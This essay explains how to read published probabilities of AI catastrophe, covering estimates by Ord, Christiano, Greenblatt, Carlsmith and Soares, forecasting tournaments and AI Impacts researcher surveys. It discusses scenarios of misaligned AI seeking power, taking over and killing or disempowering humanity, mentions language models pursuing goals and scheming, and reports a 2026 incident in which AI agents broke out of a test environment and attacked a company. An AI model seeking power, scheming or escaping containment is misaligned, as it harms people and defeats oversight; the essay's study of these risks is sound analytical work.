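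Another critic accepts Ord's even chance of human-level AI but thinks that a lot more has to go wrong afterwards. The AI must become able to dominate humanity, it must have a reason to, and it must then either kill everyone or stay in control for good. The critic gives each of these a 10% chance:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

That's 0.05%, or 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Ord had cited Hitler and Stalin as individuals who gained enormous power by manipulating others, and suggested an AI could do the same online. The critic replies that both men took over existing institutions, relying more on political skill than intellect, and that an AI without a body would struggle to inspire such loyalty. It might also settle for "good enough" instead of pursuing a goal without limit, and its aims could change, so its rule needn't be permanent.

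One reader assigned different probabilities to the same four steps (80%, 5%, 30% and 99%) and got about 1.2%. The reader then objected to the idea of a single AI taking over, because many AI systems might have a reason to seize power and might succeed by working together. The reader therefore merged the steps about power and motive and gave the combination 10%. With the other two steps unchanged, the result is about 8%, close to Ord's figure.

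The critic gives each of three steps a 10% chance, which implies a 99.9% chance of keeping our future if AI surpasses us. Ord called even 95% a strong, though not unreasonable, claim about something that doesn't exist yet. The critic's complaint that nobody can check Ord's table is stronger, because Ord writes that his numbers "aren't simply an encapsulation" of the arguments in his chapters.

### What he has said since

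Ord gave no new numbers in the 2024 talk, but he said that none of the old ones had moved very far and that for AI there had been "lots of changes, but no clear direction". When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned by trial and error. They had since been overtaken by language models, which weren't inherently agents, so the book's takeover scenario didn't directly apply. Language models had also been trained on so much human writing that the problem was now making them care about our values rather than teaching them what those values were. Ord thought they might level off near human ability because they learned from human text. But the largest technology companies had also begun to race each other, which worried him a lot.

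Some of that reassurance has since faded. In a later interview, summarized in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord says that trial-and-error training has made language models pursue goals and even scheme.

In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he stressed how uncertain this was. He meant systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. That median implies a chance above 50%, and presumably far above, that such AI arrives within the book's hundred years. Keeping the 20% would then raise his figure for AI towards the 19% in the worked example. But on The Generalist podcast, also since the book, he still put the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from all causes this century at roughly one in six. If such AI were 95% likely, he would have to cut the 20% to about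 10.5% to keep AI's part of that total at 10%.

Ord may have grounds for a lower estimate, because he still expects people to react. In the July interview, he called for a moratorium on superintelligence and argued that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build it once more capable systems had made the danger visible.

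## How do definitions, deadlines and conditions change a figure?

In April 2023, Paul Christiano quoted a few probabilities on a podcast and saw people misinterpret them. He then wrote out his answers to several versions of the question. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
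| AI takes over, counting later AIs that those systems build | 22% |
| Most humans die in a takeover within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Most humans die for any reason within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He could truthfully have given any of these figures to a journalist who asked how likely AI was to end in disaster, but none of them is a probability of extinction. The 20% is for most humans dying, and he told a reader that "most" meant more than half. The 46% is the sum of 22% for AI takeover, 9% for mass death by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for humanity ruining its prospects in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. Takeover therefore makes up slightly less than half of his highest figure.

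These distinctions are easily lost in news coverage. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes Christiano's estimate, given on the podcast Bankless, of "a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" with many or most humans dead. The headline gives only the top of his range, and most readers would take "apocalypse" to mean that nobody survives.

Christiano also warned that his numbers have about "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without learning anything new. The gap between his 20% and 22% is therefore too small to be meaningful, but his 46% is higher mostly because it refers to a different outcome.

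Two people can give similar estimates for one outcome and very different estimates for another. On Liron Shapira's show, Vitalik Buterin put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong commenter discussing those figures put extinction by 2050 at 10%, but his own p(doom) at 60%. The two men would seem to agree if asked only about extinction by 2050, but they disagree about the other outcomes that could count as doom. Extinction by 2050 accounts for at least three-quarters of Buterin's p(doom) but only a sixth of the commenter's.

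### From takeover to extinction

Some estimates give only the chance of an AI takeover, so a reader who wants the chance of extinction also needs to know how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, literal extinction is about 25% likely and the expected death toll is about half of the people alive. His estimate of half is an average over the quarter of takeovers in which everyone dies and the rest, in which about 35% of people die.

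Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, which might, for instance, boil the oceans. But he estimates that sparing humanity would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough. He puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare us at about 85%. Training might leave them with some concern for us, or someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might offer them something in return for our survival.

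After allowing for AIs that are too impatient or disorganised to act on such a small motive, he gives a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AIs that want to kill people and about 5% for killing during the seizure of power, for a total of roughly 25%.

The 85% is the weakest part of this argument, because nobody knows what such systems would want. A commenter on the post thinks the chance that they would care even a little is no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the likely result of a takeover. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects to a different step, arguing that humans would fight back rather than die passively while factories spread around them. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with an average of about 89% of people dying if AI takes over. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very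 speculative.

His 25% can still turn a takeover estimate into a rough extinction estimate. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he put AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about the deaths that would follow:

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

The 35% is the chance of a takeover within ten years, but Greenblatt counts extinction at any time in the 300 years after a takeover. The 9% is therefore the chance that AI takes over within ten years and everyone is dead within 300 years of that. The chance that everyone is dead within ten years must be lower than 9%, and the chance that AI ever causes extinction should be higher, because the 9% leaves out later takeovers and extinction without a takeover.

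Greenblatt also defines death unusually broadly. He counts people as dead if they are changed so much without their consent that they are effectively someone else, for example if every brain were rewired to approve of the AI. A few of the outcomes he counts as extinction could therefore leave everyone biologically alive.

### Six steps to 5%

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built his estimate from more steps than Ord's two. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the probability that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems that seek it against human intentions. He gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

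| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
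| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result is about 5%. If the AI in the first step becomes feasible by 2070, the same estimates give a probability of catastrophe of about 8% (0.051 ÷ 0.65). He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes catastrophe without passing through every step, and he says a later deadline would raise the number.

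Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and an omission like this can change an estimate considerably. One reviewer of his report gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe from AI. A blogger puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

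By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to over 10%. He had called the original estimate highly unstable. Using low and high values for the steps gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The increase more than doubled his estimate but was well within the uncertainty he had already acknowledged.

### Does multiplying push the answer down?

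Nate Soares makes the main objection to Carlsmith's method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the choice to multiply.

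He says that the later probabilities should usually be very high. If someone predicts a series of six surprising events and the first three happen, their reasoning was probably right, which makes the remaining three much more likely. People find it hard to imagine having learned this, and tend to estimate the probability of each step without taking the earlier ones into account.

Carlsmith agrees that this can happen and lists it among the possible biases in his report, but he replies that some predictions do require many things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you have won the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities is correct in that case, and the result should be tiny. He thinks the argument about AI needs at least three separate claims: that the AI arrives, that making it safe is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. Combining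 them into one question could hide how much has to happen.

He had also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Soares got 77% using the three-step version and about 69% using the six-step version, though he considers both too low. Doubling the number of steps lowered his answer, as he predicted, but only by eight points, so most of the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5% must have another cause. They differ most on the third step, which concerns how hard alignment is (Soares says 90%, Carlsmith 40%), and the fifth, which concerns whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a total loss of control (Soares says 95%, Carlsmith 40%). Carlsmith told Soares he had been thinking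 about revising his figure for the fifth step because the two kinds of disaster might be more closely linked than he had assumed. Raising it to 80% would by itself bring his overall estimate to just over 10%.

Some other reviewers share the worry about bias. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six numbers. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, complained that the report is about avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. Humanity could reach 2070 unharmed and still be in danger.

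Multiplying the probabilities of many steps is most useful for finding where two people disagree. The product can differ from the speaker's overall belief, as Kokotajlo's did, so readers need to know which figure the speaker is quoting.

Yoshua Bengio's public case in 2023 depended much less on a calculation. In July he put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%. In an FAQ published in June, he had written that it was uncertain whether dangerous AI was years or decades away. He argued that AI needn't surpass humans at everything to be catastrophically dangerous, since it could manipulate people or pay them to act for it. He placed catastrophe on a spectrum of harms and said the stakes made even a small probability worth taking seriously. That argument can support a call for action at 2% as well as at 20%, so it isn't a reason to prefer either figure.

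### Deadlines and scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* tested the effect of deadlines and conditions more directly, by asking the same panel of forecasters about several of them. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The conditions included a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

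| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

One panel's median estimate for one kind of event ranges from 0.08% to 10%, depending on the date and the scenario. Assuming rapid progress makes the estimate five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030.

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. A disaster that killed a billion people would count, although about seven billion would survive. The sudden death of everyone would also count, so an expert who gives 10% here should give a lower figure, possibly far lower, for sudden extinction.

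The panel also gave much higher probabilities for less severe events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A newspaper could use the same survey to report either that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not or that they put the risk of catastrophe at 1%.

An overall figure also depends on how likely each of the two scenarios is. If an expert accepts the 2100 figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, thinks rapid progress is 25% likely and treats everything else as slow, her overall figure is 4%. If she thinks rapid progress is 75% likely, it is 8%. A breakthrough in AI could therefore double her estimate without changing her mind about how dangerous advanced AI is.

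A very low figure with an early deadline is hard to interpret because several different beliefs could produce it. In an online discussion, a commenter understood the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam to put the chance that misaligned AGI kills everyone by 2032 at around one in a million, and asked him why. Achiam might think that AGI won't arrive by then, that it won't be far smarter than people, that misalignment won't be bad enough for a takeover, or that a takeover would leave survivors. He could consistently give a high figure for 2060 if the date is his main reason, or think a takeover is likely by 2032 if he expects it to leave survivors.

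### Forecasts and warnings

Like Ord, Christiano allows for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. He puts the chance that human-built AI takes over at 15%, but would raise it to about 50% if there were no such efforts. If nobody ever made an effort, he thinks an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

Someone deciding how much to save for old age should use the 15%, which is Christiano's forecast. The 50% is his estimate if people do nothing to prevent the outcome. A legislator deciding whether to fund prevention needs both figures, because the 35-point difference is his estimate of how much all the effort reduces the risk. If she saw only the 15%, she might decide that the problem was under control and cut funding that was part of the reason the figure was low.

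Warnings are hard to interpret in their own way because "no effort" is hard to define. Christiano pointed out that there is no sharp line between voluntary measures by companies and government regulation, and that firms might fix much of the problem simply to make a good product. A commenter who put the risk at over 95% used a different condition, that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient. Catastrophe is then almost certain by definition, since only luck could prevent it. His figure is of little use for judging the danger without the probability that people's efforts fall short, and he was hesitant to put a number on that.

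Much of the disagreement about how people will react is about whether they will get a warning they can survive. Soares points to Covid, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts that governments won't even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling but notes that the world reacted strongly to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI system tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's largest computing centres.

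Soares accepts that such an attack might change people's minds, but he doesn't expect one, because the AI would have to be capable of killing 50 million people but not everyone. Some of the 2026 panel's forecasters instead expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

### A checklist for reading a figure

- What has to happen? Everyone dying, most people dying, a tenth of people dying and people losing control for good are different events.
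- Which causes count? Some figures cover only AI that acts against human wishes, and others include people who use AI as a weapon.
- What is the deadline, and does it apply to the takeover or to the deaths?
- What does the speaker assume has already happened? It may be rapid progress, the arrival of superintelligence or a takeover.
- Does the figure allow for what people will do to prevent the disaster?
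- If the figure is a product of several steps, does the speaker believe the result?
- When did the speaker give it, and how far would they let it move without new evidence?

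## What do surveys of machine-learning researchers find?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about catastrophic outcomes four times since 2016. Its surveys avoid some of the problems with lists of named experts, because respondents answer the same few questions and don't need to be famous to be invited. AI Impacts publishes the results in aggregate, without names, so respondents have less reason than public figures to adjust their answers for an audience.

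In the latest round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", up from 5% on the same question in the previous round. How much weight these figures deserve depends on who answered and how they interpreted the question.

### Who takes part

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Through 2022, it drew them from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and contacted everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 researchers. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when 15% of the people contacted took part.

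The organisers try to reach researchers who have no special interest in AI risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents receive $50, and people who don't reply get several reminders. In 2022 the response rate was 8–9% before the reminders and about 17% after them. The organisers also had test respondents think aloud while taking the survey, which showed how they understood the questions.

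To keep the survey short, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random fraction of respondents. Each person gets one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The three groups should therefore hold similar views, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

At least 95% of the 2023 respondents answered one of the three versions of the question, and nearly everyone also answered a separate question about how likely AI's long-run effect was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because of this design, only about a quarter answered the version with a hundred-year deadline, which has led some readers to think that most people skipped the subject.

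### What the question covers

All three versions of the question concern extinction or similar disempowerment, but they differ in the cause or the deadline. The table gives the median answer to each version and to the separate question about extremely bad outcomes. A dash means AI Impacts had not yet added the question.

| What the respondent estimates | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of advanced AI is extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
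| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | – | – | 5% |

These figures combine the chance that AI kills everyone with the chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. A researcher who puts 2% on the first outcome and 8% on the second would answer 10%, and so would one who puts the whole 10% on everyone dying. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. As a result, nobody can tell from the answers how much of the risk is extinction.

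Extinction may be a small part of the risk that respondents are estimating. AI Impacts notes that some respondents wrote in other outcomes when given the chance, and that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about things other than extinction. Because the question also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", respondents must decide for themselves whether a comfortable life under AI systems that people can't remove is as severe as everybody dying.

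People who quote the survey often drop this distinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on developing it. The survey question covers a broader category of outcomes, of which that is the worst, and it doesn't ask respondents to assume that development continues.

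### The 2023 answers

The 2023 answers varied very widely, which the medians don't show. On the general question, with no deadline or stated cause, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. On the hundred-year version, the mean was 14.4%. IFLScience reported the 5% medians as the "mean prediction", but the actual means were about three times as high.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The share was 38% on the question about extremely bad outcomes and ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% on the three versions that mention disempowerment.

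In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought that AI surpassing humans at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Typical respondents seem to have been hopeful but unsure, so they could give disaster a substantial probability without expecting it.

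In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but the median when the question specified loss of control of AI as the cause was 10%. These numbers don't make sense as precise beliefs, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording must have had an effect, perhaps because a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

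The wording had a smaller effect than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. That share was 51.4% for the loss-of-control version and at least 41.2% for the other two, so the change in wording moved at most about one respondent in ten to an answer of 10% or more.

### Did concern double by the end of 2024?

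AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

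On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. AI Impacts also combined the 1,489 answers to all three versions. In 51% of them, the estimated probability was at least 10%, and in 26% it was at least 25%.

The two rounds together suggest that concern rose modestly. The median estimate doubled in a year, but the mean on the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, or by about an eighth. The median moved between the same two round numbers that separated the versions in 2023, and a small number of respondents can shift it from one to the other. Some of the change may also reflect a difference in who answered, since the response rate fell by a third.

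Researchers' expectations about timing changed more than their estimates of the danger. In 2022 they gave even odds that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 that date moved to 2047, but none of the medians for extinction or similar outcomes changed. These answers can be consistent because the general question has no deadline. Moving a catastrophe thirteen years earlier makes it more likely to happen eventually only if the lost time would have helped people to prevent it. By December 2024 the date had moved again, to 2042.

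The latest answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate the events of 2026, such as the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, that incident intensified the debate.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Non-response bias is distortion that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. In 2023, 85% of the researchers who received an invitation didn't take part. If all of them would have answered zero, the median for the whole group would have been zero. A large number of respondents doesn't remove this bias if the people who didn't respond held different views.

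People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are not typical, and their estimates can be high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before hearing the speakers. The median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Self-selection can't explain all of the difference from the AI Impacts results, since the audience answered more than two years later, chose from ranges and saw a slightly different question.

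AI Impacts is better protected against this because its invitation doesn't reveal the subject. Some recipients will still have recognised Grace's name or remembered an earlier round, and others will have opened the survey to look. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few left when the subject came up.

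The strongest evidence that the 5% median isn't due to already worried researchers choosing to take part comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most.

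This leaves the opposite possibility, that researchers who dismiss the risk stayed away. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve people did, and two of them said they didn't want to contribute to consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve answers from thousands of non-respondents are too few to show how common this motive is. AI Impacts doubts that as many as 10% of non-respondents had it, and says the effect on the results would be small even if they did.

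The 2023 figures support this. Of every 100 researchers invited, 15 answered and 85 didn't, so a boycott by 10% of the nonrespondents would mean eight or nine people. If they would all have answered zero, and everyone else would have answered as the actual respondents did, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5%. A much larger boycott could lower the median, but many researchers would have had to guess the subject from an email that didn't mention it.

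Some of the known gaps in the sample probably lower the figures. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and the median estimates of those who did were higher. The 2024 round probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

Those company researchers may see more danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and a person can doubt explosive growth and still worry about extinction. Women also responded less often and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions,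 but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, which could raise or lower their estimates of the danger. Non-response may well have shifted the averages by a few points, but it's hard to see how it could have produced the 5% median if most researchers thought the risk was negligible.

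### How much does the wording matter?

Wording can change researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it's strange that the dates are 69 years apart.

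Researchers' estimates also depend on the form of the question. Asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, they chose one about 17 years away. When they instead gave a probability for each of several fixed years, the chance reached 50% at 34 years.

The answers about extinction look stable compared with these gaps, but AI Impacts also varied the questions less. It asked for a percentage in all four and used the same phrase about extinction and disempowerment in three, so the results can't show how researchers would answer a really different question.

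Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing more generally and connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. Who runs the survey is a fair concern, and AI Impacts tested it by varying the logos and affiliations on its 2022 invitations. It found no systematic difference in how many people responded. The test didn't cover whether the questions themselves suggest an answer. A researcher who had never thought about human extinction may take the question as a sign that informed people consider it a real possibility.

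### Does "5%" mean a much smaller number?

Some people may write 5% when they mean something closer to one in a million, because a request for a percentage makes them think of whole numbers. In an experiment discussed by AI Impacts, Karger and colleagues (2023) showed one group examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those given without this prompting. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

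AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt they had to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%. The larger answers are also hard to explain this way, because if 5% really means less than 1%, it's unclear what 10% or 50% means. AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the tiny answers are more accurate than the usual ones. It also argues that if more thought led people to the tiny numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower answers, but they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

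These are good replies to the claim that people round up from a tiny number, but they are weaker against the possibility that many respondents have no definite number in mind. Someone with a vague sense that extinction is unlikely but conceivable might answer 5% on a percentage scale, and one in a million after reading about lightning. The scale would then be raising her answer and the lightning example lowering it, and she would have believed neither number before she was asked.

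The 5% estimate from researchers who had barely considered the subject is strong evidence that worried people didn't dominate the survey. But these researchers hadn't worked out how likely smarter-than-human machines are to end humanity, and training in machine learning doesn't supply the answer. The more closely their answers match everyone else's, the less the overall median looks like the result of expert analysis.

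The higher answers are harder to dismiss as a product of the format. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 25% or more, which nobody would write to mean a negligible risk. AI Impacts could learn a lot more by giving a random group the "1 in X" format in its next round, showing the examples to only some of them. It already assigns versions at random, so this would take little extra work.

AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. It defends them mainly as evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The forecasts do disprove that claim, and would even if the true median were 2%.

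### Other surveys

An earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2%. AI Impacts mentions this result in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and notes that the survey's question was similar but not identical to its own. The slightly different question could account for the difference between 2% and 5%, which is small compared with the difference found in the "1 in X" experiment.

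O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) got responses from roughly 4,250 researchers, about 53% more than AI Impacts did in 2023, but only 4% of the researchers they contacted responded. AI Impacts, which isn't neutral because it ran a rival survey, also criticizes them for not explaining clearly how they chose whom to contact and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed surveys.

Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, evidently this one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher can put a 10% chance on permanent disempowerment at some time in the future and still worry more about the fake videos and cyberattacks she already sees.

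AI Impacts found a similar ranking in its own 2024 sample when it asked about the next thirty years. Asked how concerning various scenarios were, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. That 46% is close to the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. So about half of the sample treats the danger as serious when somebody asks about it, and the much lower figure of 3% is for people who think of it first without a prompt. (If someone literally believed in a one-in-ten chance that everyone would die, though, you might expect that to come to mind before deepfakes. That so few people volunteer it is another reason to suspect that many of the 10% answers are loosely held or refer to something milder than extinction.)

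*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' general question, with five runs per model. The models' 10% figure matches the researchers' 2024 median, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the models learned from text that people wrote, which probably included news stories about these surveys.

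### The survey of November 2026

In early November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The figures match a survey that the publication Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, 39.2% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, which is milder than "stopping" suggests. Together, the two groups made up 54.9% of respondents.

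The published results don't include a probability of extinction. The closest question was how plausible it is that an AI system able to improve itself will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech reports that 30.4% called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. These answers can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because a respondent might find a major risk very plausible and still think humanity will almost certainly survive it. "Somewhat plausible" could also mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another.

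When respondents chose the greatest danger from AI over the next ten years, only 20.4% picked misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue the wrong goals. More picked people misusing AI (37.9%) or AI's effects on society, such as the concentration of power in a few companies (28.2%). Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 9.7% expected an extremely negative effect.

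Only 103 researchers took part. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so supporters of slowing or suspending development, a majority in the survey, could easily be a minority among researchers in general. Earlier surveys found opinion more evenly divided. In a 2025 survey that Tech Brew covered, 29% of researchers agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and four in ten disagreed.

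In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Equal shares (34%) chose a faster pace and a slower one, and 29% chose the current pace. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Opinion may have shifted much further since then, after a year of incidents and public warnings, but the Cybernews survey is too small and its question too different to show how far.

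## Why do informed groups disagree so widely?

Researchers who estimate the risk of human extinction in a survey spend a few minutes on the question and never have to defend their answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 people about four months to forecast the same events and try to change one another's minds. Eighty were experts, including 32 in AI, and the other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to good estimates that both groups could accept.

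### Four months of argument

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert, answering the same question, gave 3%, about eight times as high. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

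The two groups' estimates overlapped more than their medians suggest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) report the spread within each group in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or lower, which is below the superforecasters' median. Another quarter put it at 12% or higher, so knowing that someone is an AI expert is little help in predicting their estimate.

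Part of the difference was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the economy as profoundly. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction when they assumed that AI this powerful would arrive by then. Quadrupling their original 0.38% gives about 1.5%, which is still half of the experts' 3%, and the experts weren't assuming that such AI would arrive by 2070.

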